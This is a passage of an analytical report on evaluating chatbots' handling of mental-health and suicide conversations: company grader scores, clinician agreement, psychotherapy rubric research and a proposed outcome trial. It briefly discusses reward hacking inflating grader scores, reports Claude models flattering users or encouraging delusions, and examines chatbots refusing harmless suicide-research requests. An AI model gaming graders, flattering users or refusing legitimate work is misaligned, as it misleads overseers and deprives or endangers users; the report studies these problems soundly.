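The pairs themselves are also a problem, because each compared a response from an untrained model with one from the model trained with ClinRM. The clinicians rated clarity as better after training in 64% of pairs and worse in only about 2.5%, so a rule that always picked the trained model would have matched their clarity preferences about 96% of the time. By the same calculation, it would have matched about 95% of their preferences on organization and 69% on accuracy, close to ClinRM's own figures. The pairs that Lin and colleagues counted may differ somewhat from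 the full set, but the validation comes close to testing only whether ClinRM scores the model it trained higher. A more demanding test would use pairs in which the clinicians favored the trained and untrained models about equally often.

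## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their deployed models

Schmidgall and colleagues tested a research system in staged interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic run public chatbots, so they can also look at conversations with real users in distress. Both companies publish results, but they write and run the tests themselves and choose which details to release.

### Three measurements of one update

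In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reported how its replies had changed in three areas: mental health, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. The mental health area covers signs of psychosis, mania and delusions. Emotional reliance means an attachment to the chatbot that interferes with the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

OpenAI judged replies against its taxonomies, which are guides to desired and undesired replies, and measured the change in three ways. Automated graders scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 replies, comparing those from the October version with those from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in live traffic fell short of the guides.

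| Area | Automated score, August to October | Fall in undesired replies, automated | Fall, clinicians' ratings | Fall, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI reports the automated results as shares of compliant replies, so the third column converts them. On mental health, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction (65/73). OpenAI's headline claim of 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies comes from its live-traffic estimates.

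On mental health, the clinicians seem to have found less than half the improvement that the graders did, but the graders compared the October version with the August GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If the clinicians and the graders had applied the same standard to the same conversations, the clinicians' figures would imply that GPT-4o scored about 87% on mental health, 81% on self-harm and 95% on emotional reliance. The self-harm score is close to the August GPT-5's 77%, but the other two would make the older model far better than its successor. It seems more likely that the clinicians saw different conversations or were stricter, but OpenAI doesn't give enough detail to tell.

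OpenAI does not give the starting rate for the 39% fall in the clinicians' figures, so it could mean a drop from 50% of replies to about 30%, or from 10% to 6%. It also does not say whether the raters knew which model had written a reply. Some of the more than 170 clinicians who advised OpenAI may have both written ideal replies and rated models' replies, in which case they judged the new model against answers they had helped to supply.

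Later announcements have the same gap. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in rare high-risk cases. OpenAI says that "safe-response performance" on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The 50% could mean that the share of safe replies rose by half, from at most two-thirds, or that unsafe replies halved, perhaps from only 2% to 1%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but OpenAI doesn't say who or what scored them.

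### Hard tests and ordinary traffic

The graders and the live-traffic estimates both use the August GPT-5 as a baseline, but their results still differ, most of all on mental health. One reason is the choice of conversations. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published the same day.

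Selecting cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of conversations. On a test of only the old model's failures, the new model would score 90%, although it is no better overall. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures went into the tests, so the size of this effect is unknown. Selection can't explain the whole improvement, because the live-traffic estimates also fell by well over half, and they don't depend on the hand-picked cases.

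The live-traffic estimates depend on first detecting the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000, it would flag about 11 messages in every 10,000, and only one would be genuine. Unless a later step removed the false alarms, a 65% fall would mostly describe conversations without those signs. The self-harm estimate also covers other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so it measures the whole product.

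These conversations are rare, but they involve many people. OpenAI's estimates imply that of every million weekly users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1,500 talk explicitly about suicidal plans or intent, and 1,500 may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap.

### Experts who agree three times in four

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. It calls this "fair" reliability and gives no chance-corrected figure. That range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician rejected half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each rejected a fifth.

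With more than 1,000 conversations, the sampling error on a score of 92% is less than 2 points. The uncertainty about what counts as a good reply is much larger, because two clinicians would give opposite verdicts on roughly a quarter of replies. A score of 92% therefore means that the grader, applying OpenAI's taxonomy, accepted 92% of the replies, and a given psychiatrist might accept a different share.

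OpenAI does not report how often its graders agreed with the clinicians, so its results are much better evidence that the model improved than of how much it improved. As a made-up example, if the grader caught 80% of the bad replies from the August model, about as many as the graders in the VERA-MH validation caught, and never rejected a good one, its 73% rejection rate would mean that about 91% of the replies were bad. If it also caught 80% after the update, the true figure for October would be 10%, and the fall would still be 89%. But if the updated model had new faults that the grader tends to miss, so that the grader caught only 40%, the true figure would be 20% and the fall would be 78%. Even in that pessimistic case, the model would have improved a great deal.

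Whether the grader's catch rate fell depends partly on whether the same graders supplied the training reward, which OpenAI also does not disclose. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI credits better behaviour in general partly to its "grading during reinforcement learning" and says that it teaches the model to respond appropriately to signs of mental-health problems. This confirms that grading shapes its models, but not that the mental-health graders did. Reward hacking would make a grader report a larger gain than clinicians do, but so would different baselines and harder conversations.

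### The scores after October 2025

The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance match the percentages in OpenAI's announcement, so they almost certainly come from the same tests. But in the announcement OpenAI counts replies that comply with its "desired behaviors", while in the addendum it counts replies that contain nothing its policies disallow. The addendum's standard is less strict, since a reply can break no policy and still be cold, evasive or useless. The addendum also has two self-harm tests, but neither matches the rise from 77% to 91%, which must come from another test.

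OpenAI has kept reporting both areas in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, while changing the tests.

| Card | What the grader marks | Models compared | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation | GPT-5 August, October | 0.273, 0.926 | 0.507, 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation | GPT-5 August, October, GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.251, 0.944, 0.883 | 0.688, 0.986, 0.945 |
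| July 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.820, 0.991 | 0.915, 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user | GPT-5.5 Instant (June), GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.991, 0.981 | 0.989, 0.961 |
| September 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Astra higher | Astra higher |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) shows how unstable a single score can be. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October card and 0.688 in the November card, 16 days later. This is the drift described in an earlier section, and OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. In both cards, the October version gave about 95% fewer undesired replies on emotional reliance than the August version. For conversations about self-harm intent, the October card reported that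 the update raised the score from 0.874 to 0.933, but in the November card both versions scored 0.893.

GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI describes as more conversational, did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's fixed tests. Undesired replies rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. In early trials with live users, it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at greater length, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test but better in live trials, with high confidence. OpenAI says the fixed tests approximate a worst case because they usually consist of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

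By July 2026, OpenAI had moved both areas out of its main table of fixed conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), another model plays a difficult user and responds to the chatbot's replies, and the score is the share of all the chatbot's replies that break no policy. One bad reply in a long conversation barely lowers this score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856 on self-harm, the lowest of the seven models in the table, so 14.4% of its replies broke a policy. With 20 replies per conversation, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply would be 14.4% if the bad replies all fell in the same conversations, and about 95% if they were scattered at random. VERA-MH would rate these two cases very differently because its rating depends on the most serious fault.

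The July card also compares the same two models using two methods. With simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 95% fewer disallowed replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also took past ChatGPT conversations, had each model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. In that test the rate fell by only about 40%, from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%. Both methods rely on automated marking, so the difference probably comes mostly from the conversations, which were difficult in the simulated test and closer to everyday use in the other.

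In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an updated version of the model, reported a statistically significant drop in the self-harm score, from 0.967 for the previous default to 0.901, which means three times as many undesired replies. OpenAI released the model, saying that it had seen no increase in undesired replies in live trials and would investigate the discrepancy.

Live trials are a weak check on bad replies to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, because such replies are rare. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.05% of messages contain these signs. If the old version replied badly to 1% of those messages, a trial with a million messages per version would contain about five such replies. The trial could just detect a threefold rise, to 15. To have an even chance of detecting a 50% rise, it would need nearly 8 million messages per version.

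OpenAI states that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. The 92% from October 2025 and the 98% from August 2026 are therefore not directly comparable. Scores on the newer mental-health test may also be too close to the maximum to distinguish models well, since all six models in the August card scored between 0.977 and 0.996. On a separate test for voice conversations, OpenAI reports that its new voice model GPT-Live-1 scored higher than its predecessor on self-harm (0.96 against 0.89), the same on mental health (0.90) and lower on emotional reliance (0.82 against 0.88).

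HealthBench, which the cards also report, is more open because anyone can inspect its physician-written rubrics. OpenAI now deducts points for long replies there because longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. The researchers who trained small models against rubrics had found the same weakness. Without the deduction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. The deduction reversed their ranking, with GPT-5.1 at 50.9 and GPT-5 at 57.7.

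### Anthropic's account of Claude

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its chatbot, Claude, for conversations about suicide, but it describes a different source for the reward. Anthropic says it generally bases its view of an appropriate reply on human preference data, meaning people's feedback on how Claude should act, and on data generated from the company's own ideas about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations. Anthropic doesn't mention a clinician-written rubric or a grader in this part of training, but its description is too brief to rule either out.

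Anthropic tested models from late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, in three settings and without the system prompt used on Claude's website. In the hardest setting, Claude had to continue real conversations that users had shared, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly.

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Fall in inappropriate replies, Opus 4.1 to 4.5 |
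|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% | 68% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% | 86% |

As in OpenAI's figures, the last column shows a wider gap between the same two models on harder tests. Any single percentage for how much safer a chatbot has become therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

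Anthropic doesn't say who or what marked these replies. For a related test, on flattery and the encouragement of delusions, one Claude model played the user, another model judged the transcript, and people spot-checked the judgments. The 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. But when continuing older conversations in which Claude may have been flattering the user, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 37%. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and flattery. It had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree that users might find excessive. Anthropic's decision to publish the 10% figure makes its better figures somewhat easier to trust.

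### Counting unnecessary refusals as failures

A chatbot that answers every sad message with a helpline number gets full marks on a test that counts only harmful replies as failures. If half of the test's messages came from people in danger and half from students researching suicide prevention, the chatbot's score would fall from 100% to 50% once refusing to help the students also counted as a failure.

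Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for applicants to a research fund it launched in 2026, asks researchers to test for both kinds of failure. It also asks them to score separate qualities as pass or fail, check graders against human experts and report the agreement, and consider using a different model as the grader. It lists having a model grade itself or related models as a common fault. It suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. The table applies some of these standards to the two companies' own figures.

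| Standard | OpenAI on mental health, self-harm and reliance | Anthropic on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the grader's agreement with experts | No | No |
| Counts unnecessary refusals | Not in October 2025 | Yes |
| Uses a grader unrelated to the tested model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gives the number of test items | Over 1,000 per area in October 2025 | No |

On harmless requests about suicide, Anthropic reports refusal rates of 0.075% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Haiku 4.5. A rate of 0.075% requires more than 1,300 graded replies, so the test was probably large. In the later GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also measures helpfulness on legitimate requests, which it plots against safe handling of harmful ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. In May 2026, OpenAI also checked whether its notes about earlier warning signs had made ordinary chats worse, and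 found that users had no meaningful preference between chats with and without them.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't rerun most of these tests. In a blog post named after the system card, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison complains of "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's tests contain beyond category names such as "mental health". The missing detail matters most for borderline replies, because a reader would need to see the conversation and the policy to judge whether the grader was right.

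In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi worries less about difficult prompts than about typical performance, and welcomes OpenAI's estimates from ordinary traffic. This priority is sensible for offensive language, where an occasional lapse does little harm, but less convincing for suicide, where the worst reply matters more than the average one. A developer needs to test on both difficult prompts and ordinary traffic.

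After OpenAI's update, psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), which cites the Guardian. These examples show that the remaining failures can be serious, but not how often they happen. They are consistent with a score of 92%, which allows for eight failures in every 100 difficult conversations. In Information for Practice's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, an extract from a Guardian article, the Stanford researcher Nick Haber says that chatbots are too flexible for anyone to be sure that they will stick to an update.

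All of the companies' scores measure what the chatbot wrote, not how it affected the person reading it. Anthropic has set aside $5 million for research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. The researchers will work independently of the company and publish their tests for any developer to use. Anthropic planned to tell applicants by 5 October 2026 whether they had reached the final round, so results are still some way off.

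## Whether a higher rubric score means users are better off

No published study appears to have scored a chatbot's conversations against a clinician-written rubric and then checked whether users with higher-scoring conversations were doing better weeks later. Researchers have mostly studied either the chatbot's text or its effect on users. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a 2026 review, counts six studies of whether a chatbot helped patients and nine in which health professionals graded the text, and it names no study in both groups.

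### The nearest studies

The closest evidence comes from the company Limbic, whose software adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a general language model. In the first part of *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people had a live session with a plain language model, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a licensed therapist. The therapists practised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard CBT rubric, without knowing who or what had conducted the session. Models with the layer scored 43% higher than plain models and also outscored the therapists.

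The researchers then analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 real users. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Clinical quality scores were also higher with more exposure. The company's summary reports how quality and recovery each relate to exposure, but gives no figure for how they relate to each other.

Nobody assigned users to high or low exposure. The layer is most active during structured therapy sessions, so the people with the most exposure were probably also the most willing to work through a session. Suppose motivated users recover 60% of the time and others 30%, with or without the software. Motivation alone would produce the whole gap in recovery only if motivated users made up about 73% of the high-exposure group and 10% of the low-exposure group. That is a very large imbalance, so the software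 may well have helped, but motivation could explain a good part of the difference. Some of the users were also seeing a human therapist in Britain's National Health Service at the time.

Two other studies collected both ratings of conversations and data on the people in them, but did not set out to connect the two. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), eight physicians used rubrics to score real patients' consultations with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, and patients answered surveys before and after. The primary outcomes were safety, the quality of the dialogue, and the experience of patients and doctors, so the study was not designed to show whether patients whose consultations scored higher were healthier later. In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, two coders who did not know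 participants' outcomes checked whether each transcript contained the required features, such as naming the emotion, to confirm that the chatbot had followed its instructions.

### What psychotherapy research found

Psychotherapy researchers have tested this link in human therapists for decades. Trained raters score session recordings on a written scale, and researchers compare the scores with patients' later symptoms. Some scales measure adherence, or how closely the therapist follows the treatment manual. Others measure competence, or how skilfully the therapist delivers the treatment.

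*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 32 findings on therapists' adherence and 17 on their competence. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) examined the same relationship in children and adolescents.

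For each correlation, the last column of the table shows the estimated percentage of patients in the better-rated half of therapies who would end up in the better-off half of all patients. The estimate assumes that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve. If ratings were unrelated to outcomes, it would be 50%.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with outcome | Patients in the better-off half |
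|---|---|---|
| Adherence, adults, 2010 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Competence, adults, 2010 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Adherence, children and adolescents, 2019 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Adherence, adults, 2022 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Competence, adults, 2022 | 0.17 | 55% |
| Competence, 2022, allowing for differences between therapists | 0.03 | 51% |
| Alliance between patient and therapist | 0.22 to 0.28 | 57% to 59% |

The 2022 competence correlation of 0.17 is the most encouraging of the expert ratings, and it is statistically significant. But it comes from studies that treated every patient as independent, although several patients often had the same therapist. Some therapists may earn both better ratings and better outcomes for another reason, such as warmth. In the seven studies that accounted for shared therapists, the correlation fell to 0.03. Those studies had only 517 patients, and the 95% interval of -0.15 to 0.21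 includes 0.17, so they can't show whether differences between therapists explain the correlation.

The averages also hide differences between treatments. An earlier analysis of seven CBT studies, which Power and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.24 between competence and outcome, and 0.38 for depression. In Power and colleagues' own data, the correlation was strongest for anxiety disorders and negative for addiction. A rubric that predicts benefit for one kind of user may therefore not predict it for another.

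The alliance is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals, and researchers often measure it by asking the patient. *The Perceived Importance of Alliance and Technique Adherence within Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* cites reviews in which the alliance accounts for 5% to 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlations in the table are the square roots of those shares. The patient's view of the relationship therefore seems to predict outcomes better than an expert's view of the technique, though still weakly.

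Part of that advantage may arise because patients who are already improving rate the alliance higher, a concern noted in *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, a study of CBT for depression, found no relation between the alliance and the effect of treatment, and argues for separating questions about the relationship from questions about whether therapy seems helpful. There is even less evidence for chatbots, because the alliance questionnaires in the psychiatric intake study were inconclusive.

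### Why the correlations might be so low

Webb and colleagues give the simplest explanation, which is that adherence and competence play little part in whether symptoms improve in the treatments they reviewed. If another explanation is right, a rubric could be more useful.

Clinical trials train and supervise their therapists and may monitor recordings of their sessions, so few of them do badly and their ratings vary less than those of therapists in general. A rating that hardly varies can't predict much. If ratings vary half as much in trials, the standard statistical correction turns a correlation of 0.07 into about 0.14 for therapists in general, and 0.17 into about 0.33.

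This reading implies that the link should be stronger in ordinary clinics, where skill varies more, but so far it doesn't seem to be. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) found no association between rated adherence or competence and patients' outcomes. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence and Competence Scale* found none for competence either, although its researchers suspect the ratings were unreliable and the sample too small.

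Unreliable ratings also weaken a correlation. The observed figure is the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

According to *TherapyGym* (2026), a project that evaluates and trains therapy chatbots, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale had a reliability of 0.59 in the scale's original study. Correcting for that raises the correlations from 0.07 to 0.09 and from 0.17 to 0.22. Even with the reliability of 0.269 that Jafari and colleagues measured among psychiatrists, the correlation of 0.07 would rise only to 0.13. Poor reliability can weaken a correlation, but it can't reduce a strong one to almost nothing. Correcting for both range and a reliability of 0.59 gives correlations of about 0.18 and 0.41, which are probably close to the highest values the evidence supports.

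Therapists also adjust to each patient, which *Interpersonal Competencies* calls responsiveness. This can completely hide a technique's effect. Suppose each use of a technique improves a patient's symptom score by 2 points, and that without it an easy patient would improve by 8 points and a difficult one by 4. If a therapist uses it once with the easy patient and three times with the difficult one, both improve by 10 points. There is then no correlation between use of the technique and outcome, although each use helped.

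The same thing would happen with a chatbot that asks about suicide most often when users seem most at risk. Conversations with that question would have worse outcomes than conversations without it, even if asking always helped. A developer who studied ordinary conversations could conclude that the question was harmful and remove it. Only randomly assigning users to chatbots avoids this problem.

A model grader can further weaken the relationship between rubric scores and outcomes if it agrees only partly with human raters. The grader in *TherapyGym* had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with human raters across 11 therapy skills. If clinicians' scores correlate with outcomes at 0.17, and the grader's scores add no information about outcomes to the clinicians' scores, the grader's scores would correlate with outcomes at about 0.10 and account for about 1% of the variation in outcomes between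 users.

The comparison with psychotherapy has limits. Power and colleagues excluded treatment over the internet or by telephone, and their patients had agreed to a course of sessions with a trained person. Chatbots also vary in ways that supervised therapists don't. An untrained chatbot may encourage a delusion, for example, so a rubric could be more informative about chatbots than about therapists.

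### Automated labels and lonely users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have combined automated labels of conversations with users' own reports. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues.

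In a linked four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. Participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse.

The labels recorded what came up in a conversation, not whether the reply was good, so this does not test a rubric. But the main warning sign was total use, which no grader could measure from one conversation.

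### Why a perfect grader would not be enough

Even a grader that matched the clinicians on every criterion could produce scores that fail to predict benefit, partly because rubrics usually cover one conversation at a time. Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH to judge each conversation independently of earlier ones. They observe that a reply that is harmless on its own can become harmful if the chatbot repeats it many times within a conversation. The same is true across conversations. For example, a chatbot could suggest calling a friend every evening for six weeks, and all 42 conversations would pass even if the user never called anyone.

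Rubrics also favour acts that are easy to see in a transcript, such as giving a helpline number. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that some people don't know helplines exist, while others avoid them because a call could lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. A reply with the number would earn the same mark whether it saved someone in the first group or made someone in the second close the chat. Training could also lead chatbots to include the number routinely, as it did with safety disclaimers in the medical experiments.

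Most scores also don't account for people who leave. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be a harm. Suppose 100 people try a very cautious chatbot. Forty leave after one conversation, and the other 60 have ten conversations each. If a rubric failed all 40 conversations with the people who left and passed the other 600, the pass rate would still be 94%. In VERA-MH, many simulated users broke off in apparent frustration because Belli and colleagues had told them to stop when they expected no more useful information. The rubric then rated what the chatbot had written up to that point.

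Clinicians and users may also want different things. In Limbic's controlled trial, clinicians scored the models with the added layer above the human therapists on every dimension of competence, but users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The clinicians may have noticed skills that make no difference to users, or the users' ratings may have been too noisy to show a real difference.

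Clinicians' and users' ratings sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), licensed therapists and general participants rated answers from language models, and their ratings followed similar trends. This is some evidence that clinicians' rubrics don't reward replies that users dislike. It is weaker evidence that replies that score well help users, because people can like a reply that does nothing for them.

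Engagement is no better as a measure of whether users benefit. In Limbic's own trial, a chatbot was 2.4 times as engaging as a digital workbook with CBT exercises, but only about as effective over six weeks (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*).

### Where a rubric needs no outcome study

Some criteria are justified without evidence that higher scores leave users better off. Saltz and Leibowicz note that access to means of suicide, such as firearms, is associated with a higher risk that people act on suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that describes a method to someone in crisis has failed, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to such a chatbot to measure the harm.

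Even a study of safer differences would struggle to use deaths as its outcome. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.5% to 2.8%, researchers would need about 9,800 high-risk people in each group. Developers can't wait for such a study before deciding whether a chatbot should ask about a suicide plan, so they have to rely on clinical judgement instead.

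Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH to measure safety, not effectiveness, and they don't claim more for it. That limit seems right for most current rubrics. A low score on a criterion about suicide methods is a reason to hold back a release, but a rise from 80% to 90% on empathy is not yet evidence that users feel better.

Psychotherapy research offers some support for using quality ratings as a signal of wellbeing. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no consistent relation between CBT therapists' competence and patients' outcomes, although the most competent 10% of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. If chatbots follow the same pattern, a rubric would be good at identifying clearly bad replies but poor at ranking the many acceptable ones, which reinforcement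 learning depends on.

### A study that would test the link

Existing studies already contain most of what is needed to test whether higher rubric scores mean users are better off. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Users answered one question each about sleep, life satisfaction, relationships and activity at the start and after four weeks. All of these improved slightly, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

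Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. The sample also includes only people who answered in both weeks, so anyone who gave up on Ash and stopped answering is missing. The questions are a good example to follow, because they ask about the user's life.

A useful trial would randomly assign people who come to a chatbot for support to one of several versions with different rubric scores. Another group would get a good self-help workbook, to show whether any version is better than a cheap alternative. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared one chatbot session with a survey-only control and followed people for seven days. The chatbot group was much more likely to recommend the experience, but this design can show only whether a chatbot helps. Testing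 whether a higher-scoring chatbot helps more requires comparing versions with each other.

The grader would score every conversation, an advantage over psychotherapy research, where raters scored about a third of the sessions on average. Several clinicians would score the full history of each person in a random sample of users, without knowing which version that person had used or how they had fared. The researchers would report the agreement between the grader's scores and the clinicians' scores, following Anthropic's guidance.

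The main outcome would be the user's own distress, measured before the first conversation and again after one week, four weeks and three months. Loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people would be worth measuring too. An early outcome can be chosen because it predicts a later one, as in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025). In that study, 106 smokers reported how confident they were of quitting just before a chatbot session, just after it and a week later. The researchers used the change over the week as their main measure because earlier work had found it the best predictor of later success in quitting. After a week, about 60% of the smokers were more confident than before the session, 28% were equally confident and the rest were less so.

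Researchers would have to contact everyone at each point, especially people who had stopped using the chatbot. The table shows how many people each version would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two versions, and how many to enrol if 30% don't answer the last survey.

| Difference between versions, in standard deviations | Users needed per version | Users to enrol per version |
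|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 9,000 |

Ash's users improved by about 0.2 standard deviations, including whatever improvement would have happened anyway. Two versions of the same chatbot will probably differ by less, so a trial comparing them could more realistically aim to detect a difference of 0.10. Such a trial would be large for psychotherapy research but small for a company with millions of users.

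A trial of two versions of a chatbot would show whether the higher-scoring one helped people more. It would not validate the rubric, because the versions' responses would also differ in length, tone and other things that the score doesn't capture. Validating the rubric would take many such comparisons, to see whether larger gains in score reliably go with larger gains for users. With ten comparisons, the correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A developer that followed up a random sample of consenting users after every major update could collect ten comparisons in a few years, if it kept the rubric and the outcome questions the same.

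Every version in such a trial would first have to meet the criteria on suicide methods and immediate danger, so the trial would test the parts of the rubric on which clinicians disagree most, such as warmth, boundaries and how hard to push someone to turn to other people.
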